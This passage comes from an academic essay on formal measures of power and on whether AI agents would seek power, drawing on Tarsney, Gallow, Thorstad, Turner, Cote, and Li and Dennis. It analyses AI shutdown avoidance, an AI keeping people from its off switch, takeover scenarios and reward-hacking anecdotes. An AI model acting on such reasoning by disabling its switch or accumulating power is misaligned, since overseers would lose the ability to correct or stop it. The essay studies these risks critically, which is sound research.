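The measures described so far, whether they use option sets or causal influence, express how much an agent could do, not what it will do. Several philosophers think the argument that AI agents will seek power is weakest where it moves from "power is useful for most goals" to "this agent will seek power", and a better measure of power would do little to strengthen that step.

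### A randomly chosen agent at a fork

Tarsney works out how much of that step we can prove while assuming almost nothing about the agent's goals. In his decision trees, each path from a fork leads to a smaller tree $t$, which offers a set $\mathcal L(t)$ of lotteries. If $u(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$ to the agent, and $l(o)$ is the probability of $o$ in lottery $l$, the smaller tree is worth

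$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal L(t)} \sum_o l(o)\,u(o).$$

The agent takes the path that is worth most and picks at random if there is a tie.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals treats its utility function $u$ as random. Tarsney requires that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, that every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and that indifference between all outcomes has probability zero. On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more.

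Suppose a town will build a park, a library or a pool, and an AI agent can take one of two jobs there. In the first job it chooses between the park and the library, and in the second it chooses among all three. Assume the agent has a single favourite project, which is equally likely to be any of the three. With probability 1/3 its favourite is the pool, and it strictly prefers the second job. Otherwise both jobs let it build its favourite, so it picks either job with equal probability. It therefore takes the job with more power with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac23$.

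The general proof has the same two parts. If the larger set contains a lottery that the smaller one lacks, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set. (Geometrically, a flat boundary can separate a point from a closed convex set, and the direction of the boundary gives the utilities.) Slightly different utility functions also rank it above everything in the smaller set, so an agent strictly prefers the larger set with some positive probability $q$. Otherwise the agent is indifferent, because the larger set contains the smaller one and so can't be worse, and it picks at random. The agent therefore chooses more power with probability $(1+q)/2$, which is more than one half.

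Some gains in power attract every agent that isn't indifferent. Suppose that without any influence each project has a probability of 1/3, and that a little influence lets the agent raise one project to 0.4 and lower the others to 0.3. If its utilities for the best, middle and worst projects are $b$, $m$ and $w$, the influence is worth

$$\frac{2b - m - w}{30},$$

which is always positive. Tarsney proves that this happens whenever the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly might.

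But we can't infer from the result what an agent would give up for more influence. Suppose that seeking influence carries a risk $p$ that the town builds the agent's least favourite project. An agent that values only the pool, with utilities 1, 0 and 0, accepts the risk if $0.4(1-p) > 1/3$, or $p < 1/6$. An agent equally happy with the pool and the library accepts it only if $0.7(1-p) > 2/3$, or $p < 1/21$. A 10 per cent risk would therefore deter the second agent but not the first, although both want influence.

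Tarsney also uses the framework to support some older claims about convergent means. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so it loses no options. He admits that both arguments are idealised. An idle machine still differs from one that is off, and an agent that cares about the difference could prefer to be off.

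It is also ambiguous to say that a means serves a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what "promoting" a goal means. Tarsney's framework avoids much of this problem by comparing each option with the others at the same choice point, though it requires the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility.

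### Positions that power cannot rank

In practice, most choices open some options and close others, so neither position's set of lotteries contains the other's. Turner and his co-authors handled such cases by swapping some states for others, and Tarsney tries the same idea. One position then has more power than another if its set would contain the other's after we swap some outcomes. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power, but not always more likely.

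For example, suppose one path gives the park a probability of 1/2, the library 1/3 and the pool 1/6. The other path lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One gives the park 1/3 and the library 1/2, the other gives the park 1/6 and the library 2/3, and both give the pool 1/6. Swapping park and library in the first path's lottery produces the first of these two, so the second path offers a copy of the first path's lottery plus one more. The pool's probability is the same in every lottery, so every agent that prefers the park to the library takes the first path, and every agent that prefers the library takes the second. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have taken the second path anyway, so the odds of an agent taking either path remain even.

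Tarsney goes on to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof uses a pair of positions like the following:

- Blocking: the agent rules out one project, and each of the other two has a probability of 1/2.
- Backing: the agent picks one project, which then has a probability of 3/5, while the others have 1/5 each.

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 for its favourite project, 0 for its least favourite and $m$ for the one in between. Blocking is worth $(1+m)/2$ and backing is worth $(3+m)/5$, so the agent should block if $m > 1/3$ and back if $m < 1/3$. An agent that would be happy with most outcomes therefore blocks to prevent the worst one, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless backs its favourite.

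An observer who knows nothing about the agents' goals can't say which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney's three conditions allow almost all agents to have $m$ near 1, or almost all to have $m$ near 0. So whichever job we call more powerful, some permitted distribution makes random agents prefer the other.

A numerical measure will still produce a ranking. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.625 for blocking and 0.6 for backing, and two agents in three would choose to block. Empowerment is also higher for blocking, at about 0.58 bits compared with 0.21 for backing. But if most agents want one thing and care little about the rest, most will choose backing, which ranks lower on both measures. Choosing a different measure doesn't solve this problem, because the missing information is about the agents' goals.

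*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. Whatever an agent wants, no position is better for it than absolute power, and most are strictly worse. The agent that values only the pool would accept a risk of up to 2/3 to go from no influence to absolute power, compared with 1/6 for the small gain in influence. The agent that is happy with two projects would accept a risk of up to 1/3 for absolute power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because the value of a position changes continuously with the lotteries it offers.

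Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already have good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal for it. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing power is risky. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could easily take over the world. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to seek power involves more complicated trade-offs.

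### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Tarsney's comparison requires the same outcome to be available by different paths, and Gallow thinks real decisions are usually not like this. The AI in the town, for example, might care whether the pool came from its own order or from a vote. If we describe outcomes in enough detail to include such differences, no two actions can lead to the same outcome, so one set of lotteries never contains the other.

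Gallow also treats the agent's desires as random. He assumes that every outcome has the same average value, that each value is as likely to lie a given distance above this average as below it, and that the values are independent of one another. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if one is to acquire a data centre and the other is something trivial.

With three or more actions, a small asymmetry appears. If the values follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the expected utility of action $A$ is

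$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome $W$ if the agent does $A$. An action with a certain result has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, while a coin toss between two results has about $0.71\sigma$, because a good result and a bad one partly cancel out. Suppose one action has a certain result and two others each lead to a coin toss between results of their own. The certain action is best with a probability of about 37 per cent, and each of the others with about 32 per cent. It is also more likely than either of them to be the worst.

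Gallow therefore finds a bias towards leaving less to chance. He also finds biases towards preserving one's present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement as such. An agent that improves its own mind may even leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what the improved version will choose.

When Gallow discussed a draft on a forum, a commenter objected to his treatment of decisions with several steps. The commenter argued that if an agent chooses a complete plan at the start, Gallow's result about pairs applies to plans, but the prediction that agents seek power is about what the plans have in common. Any two plans can be equally likely to win even though nearly all the winning plans begin with better technology. Gallow answered that two biases compete. A first step that opens up more plans has more chances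 to lead to the best one, but those plans may also be less predictable. He did not know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

The objection seems right to me only if we also give up one of Gallow's assumptions, and a small example shows which one. A robot on a circular track 180 metres long has ten turns and wants to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the track. Each turn, it can stay put or roll one metre either way. Or it can use the first turn to fit a better motor and then roll ten metres at a time.

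The robot can finish at 21 points without the motor and at only 18 with it. For any two of these points, the target is equally likely to be closer to either one. Fitting the motor is still strictly better for every target more than 15 metres from the start, or five targets in six, because the 18 points are spread all round the track.

This example satisfies Gallow's first two assumptions about values but not the third, independence, because a robot that likes one finishing point will also like the points next to it. Most goals we can describe also violate independence, since someone who wants their house at 21 degrees won't usually hate it at 22. The assumption therefore seems a poor model of ignorance about goals. But replacing it requires saying which outcomes an unknown AI would regard as similar, which is already a substantial claim about what the AI wants.

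### From some power to all of it

An agent might pursue power without doing great harm. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take convergence arguments seriously, grant that an AI may want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. Similarly, a state that seeks power need not obliterate its rivals, since it may give some weight to the people who live in them.

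According to Thorstad, the tendency to avoid shutdown that Turner and colleagues derive would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. This seems to understate the problem slightly, because an AI that reliably prevents shutdown has already taken one important decision away from people. But Thorstad is right that losing one decision is far from losing all of them, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture the further step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense.

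Thorstad's second objection is to predicting what an agent will do from what it would do if its goals were rearranged. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, because it acts on the values it has, even if most ways of rearranging those numbers would make it stay on. Thorstad compares a person who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would rank one of the other options above helping, but this gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent person to hurt her.

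The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. That depends on how designers choose goals and how training instils them, neither of which the theorem covers.

To illustrate the problem, Thorstad imagines that engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Suppose the agent could settle in one of two rooms outside or one of 98 Dreamland states, all with independent random values. Dreamland then contains the best state 98 per cent of the time. Either this simple change would make most agents harmless, or agents would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, in which case counting states is a bad way to predict their behaviour.

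Defenders of the theorem should accept the second alternative. If all the Dreamland states have the same value, Dreamland is best only one time in three, so an agent with most goals again does better by staying outside. The conclusion about shutdown avoidance still holds, but only because we have assumed that agents mostly care about what happens outside Dreamland. That assumption is plausible for an AI with a job to do, but it is based on knowing something about the AI's goals rather than on counting states.

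A 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to showing harm to others, and it doesn't rely on rearranging goals. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities over separate regions of the universe. Suppose the best and worst states of the region where people live differ by at most $c$ in utility to the agent. If resources from that region would let the agent gain more than $c$ elsewhere, every optimal plan uses them. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning, which he does because he doesn't care about their welfare. Designers could also keep the theorem's condition from being met by making $c$ large enough or capping what the agent can gain elsewhere.

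The theorem identifies the danger more precisely than the counting arguments do. If the possible gains elsewhere have no limit, they can outweigh any fixed concern for people. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", but thinks we lack evidence that training would produce it.

Training has gone wrong in small ways. An agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head, and another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. When he told the language model GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it still refused to give everyone tumours for research. That is some evidence that a capable system can interpret an instruction sensibly, but a model's answers in a chat are weak evidence of how it would act over a long task with real opportunities.

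Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, but he says that if the first superintelligent agent were only as likely as not to seek power, that would be more than enough to worry about. He and Thorstad disagree more about the burden of proof than about the theorems. Thorstad wants a positive argument that an AI would go as far as causing a catastrophe, while Tarsney thinks a default tendency to seek power is alarming unless we can be confident we have removed it.

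### Turner's doubts about his own theorems

Turner has since warned against reading his theorems as claims about trained systems. He added a warning to Stavrianos's post against treating reward signals as an AI's goals, and it applies to the original paper too, because that paper is about optimal policies for a reward function. He compares reward signals to a learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the system. Training may instill a goal other than the reward, just as a dog given a biscuit for sitting may come to like sitting, its owner, or the kitchen where it was trained.

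Turner has said that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* makes this mistake very strongly and that its sequel on retargetable decision-makers, written with Tadepalli, makes it less strongly. He still thinks the results are informative about systems that choose actions for the sake of outcomes they represent internally, such as the number of diamonds an action would produce.

To apply them to a trained network, we would therefore have to know that it makes decisions in this way and that different rewards would have given it different internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli say that the second point is speculation. The warning doesn't affect Tarsney's proofs, which start from the agent's own utilities and don't involve rewards, but it makes it harder to say which utilities a training process is likely to produce.

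### Would an agent that values options leave people alone?

Some writers argue instead that the value of open options gives an agent a reason to preserve people. An agent that can't predict what it will need in the distant future should avoid irreversible steps, they say, and destroying people would close off futures because people produce ideas that the agent could not have produced by itself. This reason lasts only while people open up more possibilities than they close. Gallow, as Thorstad reports, makes the more modest point that disempowering humans might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

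The first difficulty is that POWER averages over many goals because we don't know which one the agent has, but the agent may know. An agent that wants a pool, and knows how to get one, has no reason to keep the option of a library open. It needs to keep other options open only if it is unsure how to achieve its goal or expects the goal to change. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes would make it try to prevent such changes.

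Suppose that it is unsure, and so values options for their own sake. By itself it has nine possible projects, whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the best is worth 0.9 on average. People would invent ten more, which raises the average to 0.95. But there is a probability $p$ that they switch the agent off, which is worth 0.5 on average. Leaving them alone is better if

$$0.95(1-p) + 0.5\,p > 0.9,$$

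that is, if $p$ is below about 11 per cent. If the agent already has 99 projects and people would add 100, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. The case for restraint is therefore weakest for an agent that can do almost everything without help, and this is also the agent for which Tarsney's prediction is strongest.

Other people need not reduce an agent's power at all. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. At the other extreme, in the constant-sum games Stavrianos studied, the players' POWERs add up to a fixed total at equilibrium, so any POWER people keep is POWER the AI lacks. An argument for restraint based only on the ideas people contribute leaves out how far their goals conflict with the agent's.

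Another commenter on Gallow's draft suggested that the bias he describes towards leaving less to chance could count against keeping people alive, since a world without other agents might be more predictable. Gallow replied that by "bias" he means only a probability above $1/N$ in a choice between $N$ actions, which is far too weak to predict that an AI would eliminate anyone.

The calculation above also left out a third possibility, which is that the agent could keep people alive and inventive but deny them access to the switch. This would give it the full 0.95 without any risk. Unless people would stop inventing under those conditions, an agent that values options would prefer this to leaving them alone.

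## What to assume about the other agents

An AI that takes control of its own off switch can still leave people many other options. How free those people are depends partly on what the AI would do if they tried something it disliked, so any measure for several agents has to include an assumption about how the others will act. We can assume that they keep doing what they are already doing, that they respond to what an agent does, or that they act in whatever way is worst for that agent.

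The lamp example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose again that light and darkness are worth independent random amounts between 0 and 1 to the person. The person's POWER, the average of the best reward they can expect given how the AI behaves, is then:

| What the AI does | Direct | Veto | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its switch at 1, as the person knows | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
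| Tosses a coin and hides the result | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| Sees the person's switch and picks the worse outcome for them | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Sees the person's switch and picks the better outcome for them | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With exclusive-or wiring, a hostile AI that moves last can produce either outcome, so the person always gets the worse one, which is worth 1/3 on average. With the veto, the AI can keep the room dark but can't light it against the person's wishes, so the person can guarantee darkness, which is worth 1/2 on average.

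The person's POWER under the direct wiring is the same whatever the AI does, so an observer who can't predict the AI can still determine it. Under the other two wirings, it depends on the AI's intentions.

### When one agent can see the other's switch

Information matters as well as intentions. With exclusive-or wiring and a hidden coin toss, the person has zero bits of control over the lamp. Now suppose an indicator shows them how the AI has set its switch. The wiring and the AI's behaviour stay the same, but the person can choose between four plans:

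| Plan | Lamp if the AI's switch is at 0 | Lamp if the AI's switch is at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | Dark | Lit |
| Always choose 1 | Lit | Dark |
| Copy the AI's setting | Dark | Dark |
| Choose the opposite setting | Lit | Lit |

The last two plans let the person decide whether the lamp is lit, so the person's empowerment rises to 1 bit. Rommeswinkel's measure may rise by less, because it depends on how often the person uses each plan. If they use all four equally often, it gives 0.5 bits.

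With the veto wiring, the indicator leaves empowerment at 0.32 bits, because copying the AI produces the same results as always choosing 1, and choosing the opposite produces the same results as always choosing 0. So the veto gives the person more control than exclusive-or when the AI's switch is hidden, but less when it is visible.

If the AI can see the person's switch instead, holding the AI's behaviour fixed could mean two things. Suppose the wiring is exclusive-or and the AI always copies the person, so the room stays dark. If we hold the AI's *setting* fixed, the person could light the lamp by flipping their switch, so their menu has two items. If we hold the AI's *rule* fixed, the AI flips its switch too and the lamp stays off, so the menu has one item. Basteck and Lojkine avoid this ambiguity by studying mechanisms in which everyone reports once and honesty is always best. For an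 AI that reacts faster than a person can, holding the setting fixed would include an option that the person never really has.

### A buyer who ties his own hands

So far, an agent with more options has never been worse off while the others' behaviour stayed the same, but it can be if they respond to those options. Suppose a used car is worth \$10,000 to a buyer and \$4,000 to its owner. The owner names a price in whole thousands, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Both gain from a sale at any price from \$5,000 to \$9,000. An owner who knows this asks for \$9,000, and the buyer accepts because he still gains \$1,000.

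Now suppose that the buyer first makes a public and binding promise never to pay more than \$5,000. If the owner can verify the promise, her best move is to ask for \$5,000. The buyer has thrown away most of his options and gains \$5,000. Here is what the measures give for him:

| Measure | Before the promise | After it, if she still asks \$9,000 | After it, if she asks \$5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
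| Possible results (each price, or no sale) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Menu size | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best gain available | \$1,000 | \$0 | \$5,000 |

If we assume the owner carries on as before, the promise was a mistake by every measure. If we assume she responds, the menu and empowerment return to their old values, and only the measure that accounts for what the buyer wants improves. Similarly, multi-agent POWER rises when averaged over goals that mostly favour low prices, but stays at 2/3 when the outcomes are given independent random values.

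Causal measures do reflect the promise when applied to the owner. Before the promise, she could bring about any of the six results by naming a price, so her empowerment was $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits. Afterwards she can only sell for \$5,000 or not sell, so her empowerment is 1 bit. The buyer's better bargaining position therefore appears only as a loss of control for the owner.

A buyer who can bind himself to any maximum price can choose among all six results, because the owner will ask for whatever maximum he sets. This ability gives him 2.58 bits, but using it leaves him with 1 bit. It can also prevent a sale. If he binds himself to a lower maximum when the owner has already bound herself never to sell for less than \$9,000, they lose the \$6,000 they could have shared.

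Edouard Harris and Simon Suo found a similar pattern in simulations in 2022. They placed two agents in a grid of cells and calculated each agent's POWER at different positions. In one grid with a dead-end corridor, an agent that looked far enough ahead valued being able to trap the other agent there. But on average over its possible goals, it was better off not doing so, because it would have had to stand at the mouth of the corridor, where it lost most of its own options.

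Across the series, agents whose final goals did not conflict competed, on average, over useful positions. Harris describes this as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, at least in the settings they studied. It is good evidence about which positions are useful in those grids, but much weaker evidence about what a trained AI system would do, because POWER averages over goals that the system may not have. Harris also accepts that the human-AI version is a useful model of alignment in the limit, but not of the transition towards it.

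### Changes that others can react to

The buyer's promise works only because the owner learns of it before she names a price. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a precise way to express this condition. Its *causal games* are diagrams in which arrows show what influences what, and some of the variables are agents' decisions. Each decision also gets a second variable, which represents the rule the agent uses to make it. The model can then place an outside change before the agents choose their rules, so that they can adapt to it, or afterwards, when they can't.

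In their main example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees only whether the worker has a degree. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working or 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard-working one away.

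In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone without a degree and rejects anyone who has one. Rejecting graduates doesn't reduce the firm's payoff, because no applicant has a degree. The worker gets a payoff of 5. If somebody forces the worker to go to university after the firm has chosen this rule, the firm rejects the worker, who then gets −1.5 on average.

If the firm knows in advance that all workers must go to university, it learns nothing about them from a degree. Hiring then brings it 0.5 on average and rejecting −0.5, so it hires everyone and the worker gets 3.5. Being sent to university therefore lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5 if the firm can choose a new rule and by 6.5 if it can't. The hiring system sees the degree and responds to it in both cases.

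The game has other equilibria, so a question about a hidden change may have several answers. Hammond and colleagues find that forcing the worker to attend university without the firm's knowledge leaves the worker with −1.5 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. They also consider a lottery, announced in advance, that sends half of all workers there. The firm again hires everyone, and the worker gets 4.25 on average.

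A commitment is a change of this kind that an agent makes to its own rule. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) analyse one in a game where a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower chooses L | Follower chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

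T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects T and chooses L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to B secretly, the follower chooses L and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their payoffs give 1.) A leader with one action left can therefore do better or worse than a leader with two, depending only on whether the follower knows about the commitment.

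The leader can do even better by committing to a random choice. If it plays T with probability 2/3, the follower is just willing to choose R, and the leader gets about 3.67. The follower then gets 2/3, compared with 1 when nobody commits and 2 when the leader commits to B. So a commitment can help or harm the other agent, and we can't tell which from the number of options the leader gives up.

Mishra and colleagues extended the framework to changes that only some agents know about. They use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both betray each other. If only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Each prisoner does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and serve four years in total.

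Suppose the authorities decide to free both prisoners if both stay silent, but tell only Alice. Staying silent is now a best reply for her if she expects Bob to stay silent too, and Mishra and colleagues assume that she stays silent half the time. Bob hasn't heard about the offer and always betrays. The expected total sentence rises to 4.5 years, even though the authorities only made one outcome better. To predict the effect of a new option, we therefore need to know who else has heard about it.

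### Options that last only while someone permits them

Suppose a slave's master never interferes and even gives the slave an allowance. This master lets the slave choose, rather than making good decisions on the slave's behalf, so the slave has as many options as a free person. Causal measures don't distinguish the two either, because the slave's choices determine what happens. But the master could change his mind and take those options away.

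The lamp has the same feature. Under the veto wiring, if the AI reliably leaves its switch at 1, the person has a menu of two items, a POWER of 0.667 and an empowerment of 1 bit. These figures match those under direct wiring, where the AI has no influence.

Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, tries to measure the difference. He builds on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a person is unfree if somebody else *could* arbitrarily interfere with their choices, even if nobody does. Christian List and Laura Valentini hold a similar view but count any power to interfere, including justified power. On both views, an option must remain available when the world changes, and Cote asks how much the world could change before the option was lost.

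He grades each option $x$ between 0 and 1. An option that is not available now has a grade of 0. For an option that is available now,

$$m(x) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{d(x)}{D}\right),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from the actual world to the nearest possible world in which the option is unavailable, and $D$ is the distance beyond which we stop looking. Distance here means how different the world would have to be. Cote bases it on David Lewis's theory of statements such as "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war", which compares possible worlds by their similarity to ours. In its simplest form, his measure of a person's freedom is the sum of the grades of all their options. If every grade is 0 or 1, this is the Pattanaik–Xu count.

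Suppose that the AI's changing its mind is a small departure from how things are, at one tenth of the distance $D$, and that it can flip its switch after the person has chosen. Suppose also that it has so far left its switch at 1 and that nothing else threatens the person's options:

| Wiring | Grade of darkness | Grade of light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Veto | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
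| Exclusive-or | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The order is the same as for POWER when the AI does its worst. Unlike that version of POWER, Cote's measure still gives the person some credit for options the AI could remove but hasn't.

The grades describe how easily an option could disappear, not how likely it is to disappear. A kind master may be very unlikely to interfere, so discounting the slave's options by that probability would hardly change the total. Grading by ease has a practical advantage when nobody knows an AI's goals, because we may have a much better idea of what the AI could do than of how likely it is to do it.

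Cote also applies the measure to a case from the economist Amartya Sen. Alice is disabled and needs help with everyday tasks. At first gangs keep helpers away, then a charity provides some, and finally she can afford to employ her own. Measures of what she can actually do rise only when the charity arrives, while on Pettit's view her situation improves only when she no longer depends on anyone's goodwill. The sum of grades rises both when the charity arrives and when she can employ her own helpers.

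This approach has several drawbacks, most of which Cote points out himself. Judgements about the distance between possible worlds are vague, and he ranks one person above another only if the ranking holds under every reasonable measure of distance, so many pairs remain unranked. Someone with one secure option also ranks above someone with one insecure option, although neither has any choice. And the grades don't reflect how likely a person is to succeed at something they are able to attempt, so he thinks we need a separate measure for that.

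Ian Carter and Ronen Shnayderman raise a different objection, that every option seems equally fragile because there is always a very similar world in which you suddenly die. Cote suggests counting only worlds in which somebody arbitrarily takes the option away, or measuring what share of nearby possible worlds leaves the option intact.

Adding up the grades also lets many insecure options outweigh a few secure ones. For example, 21 options that depend on a master's goodwill, graded 0.1 each, outweigh two secure options. Cote proposes a variant in which extra security matters more for options that have little of it, but this seems to make the problem worse. If we take the square root of each grade, for example, each insecure option counts for about 0.32, so seven outweigh the two secure ones. A measure meant to show what is wrong with slavery should probably give insecure options less weight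 than their grades, not more.

### Training agents to limit their exposure

Cote measures how easily somebody could remove a person's options. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure how much reward an agent would lose if another agent turned against it for a single step. Let $V_i$ be the total reward agent $i$ expects if everybody behaves as usual, and $V_i(a_j)$ what it expects if agent $j$ takes action $a_j$ now and then returns to its usual behaviour. The power of $j$ over $i$ is

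$$V_i - \min_{a_j} V_i(a_j).$$

This combines two assumptions, since $j$ takes the action that is worst for $i$ at one step and acts as usual at all others. If every action available to $j$ takes the same 10 points from $i$, the difference is zero and $j$ has no power, because $j$ cannot make $i$ worse off than it would by acting as usual.

Li and Dennis then trained agents to maximise their reward minus this exposure, weighted by $\lambda$. In a simple game, a bold action earns 3 if the other player cooperates and nothing if they attack, while a cautious action earns 2 in either case. The bold action is worth $3 - 3\lambda$ and the cautious one 2, so an agent prefers the cautious action once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

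The penalty has to apply in every situation, including those that arise only after another agent has misbehaved. If it applied only at the start, agents would stop taking precautions after the first betrayal, when they have most reason to be careful. Li and Dennis also prove that a stable combination of strategies always exists. Their proof replaces the penalty with a small chance that an adversary takes over another agent for one step.

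They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen, where two agents make soup from either three onions or three tomatoes. One agent can reach only the onions and the other only the tomatoes. Each has a private pot, and they share a closer one in the middle. In the time available they can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other uses its own, but only eight if both use their private pots. The plan for nine soups is risky because the other agent can ruin the soup in the shared pot with one wrong ingredient.

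Li and Dennis compared ordinary training with two methods of limiting exposure. One subtracts the penalty at every step, and the other makes the partner misbehave at random during training, with probability $\lambda$ at each step. The results for $\lambda = 0.25$, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training method | Reward | Exposure of the first agent | Exposure of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
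| Reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Random misbehaviour | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

Subtracting the penalty reduced the agents' reward by 10 per cent and their exposure, summed over a whole run, by about 60 per cent. In a second version, $\lambda$ was 0.0001 and the agents lost 100,000 points if mixing the ingredients caused an explosion. Agents trained only for reward earned 104.7 and had average exposures of about 140,000 and 242,000, though the exposures varied greatly between runs. Agents trained with the penalty earned 94.2 and had exposures of 138 and 132. Training with random misbehaviour did not remove the danger, presumably because the misbehaviour happened only about once in 10,000 steps. Agents trained this way earned 105.0 and had exposures of about 297,000 and 78,000.

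These experiments are three years old and used small agents that shared a reward, so no agent had its own reason to work against its partner. A real opponent could also misbehave for more than one step. Calculating the penalty requires a simulator that can go back to an earlier moment and try a different action, which is easy in a video game but not in an office.

A more important limitation is that each agent learns to reduce its own exposure to the others. If an AI trained this way worked with a person who could switch it off, it would be highly exposed to that person and would have a reason to avoid or disable the switch. To protect people with this method, designers would have to penalise the AI for people's exposure to it rather than for its own exposure to them.

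### Assistants that maximise empowerment

Designers could tell an AI to increase what people can do, instead of limiting the harm it could do. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment would not need to know what the person wants. With the veto wiring, it would leave its switch at 1. With exclusive-or, it could leave its switch in either position, as long as the person knew which. The person would benefit in both cases, because their empowerment would rise to 1 bit.

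But the assistant would have no reason to give up its switch. The person already has the maximum empowerment of 1 bit, so rewiring the lamp to give the person sole control would add nothing. Cote's total, by contrast, would rise from 1.1 to 2 if the assistant replaced the veto with direct wiring. An assistant that maximises empowerment could therefore become a benevolent master without lowering its score on that objective.

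It might also give bad advice to the car buyer. He has 2.58 bits of control over the price while he can still make any promise, and 1 bit after promising to pay at most \$5,000. An assistant that tried to keep this figure high would talk him out of the promise, and he would pay \$4,000 more for the car. The same problem arises whenever somebody makes a lasting decision, such as signing a lease. A baby would be more powerful than most adults if power meant only having many options open.

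Other people may lose control too. Suppose a neighbour has a lamp that lights only if the neighbour's switch is at 1 and the AI's switch is at 0. If the AI sets its switch by a hidden coin toss, the person and the neighbour each have an empowerment of 0.32 bits. If the AI maximises only the person's empowerment, it will leave its switch at 1, which gives the person 1 bit and the neighbour none. Telling it to maximise the sum of their empowerment wouldn't protect the neighbour, because leaving the switch at 1 raises the sum from 0.64 bits to 1.

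## Which outcomes count as an agent's own

In the example of the two neighbours, it was obvious which lamp belonged to whom. Every measure of freedom relies on judgements like this, because we have to decide when two outcomes differ and which differences matter to which agent before we can count options or calculate mutual information.

### One lamp, described in two ways

Suppose the person's switch has three positions, off, white and red, and nobody else can affect the lamp. The person chooses off half the time, and white and red a quarter of the time each. If we describe the lamp only as dark or lit, the person has two options, and the mutual information between their choice and the outcome is 1 bit. If we also record the colour, they have three options and the mutual information is 1.5 bits, even though the switch and lamp are the same.

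Now take a different lamp, which the person can only turn on or off. Whenever it is on, a random device picks the colour. Recording the colour again gives three possible outcomes, but the mutual information stays at 1 bit, because the colour reveals nothing about what the person chose. With independent uniform rewards for the outcomes, the measures are:

| Description of the outcome | Possible outcomes | Mutual information (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
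|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or lit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
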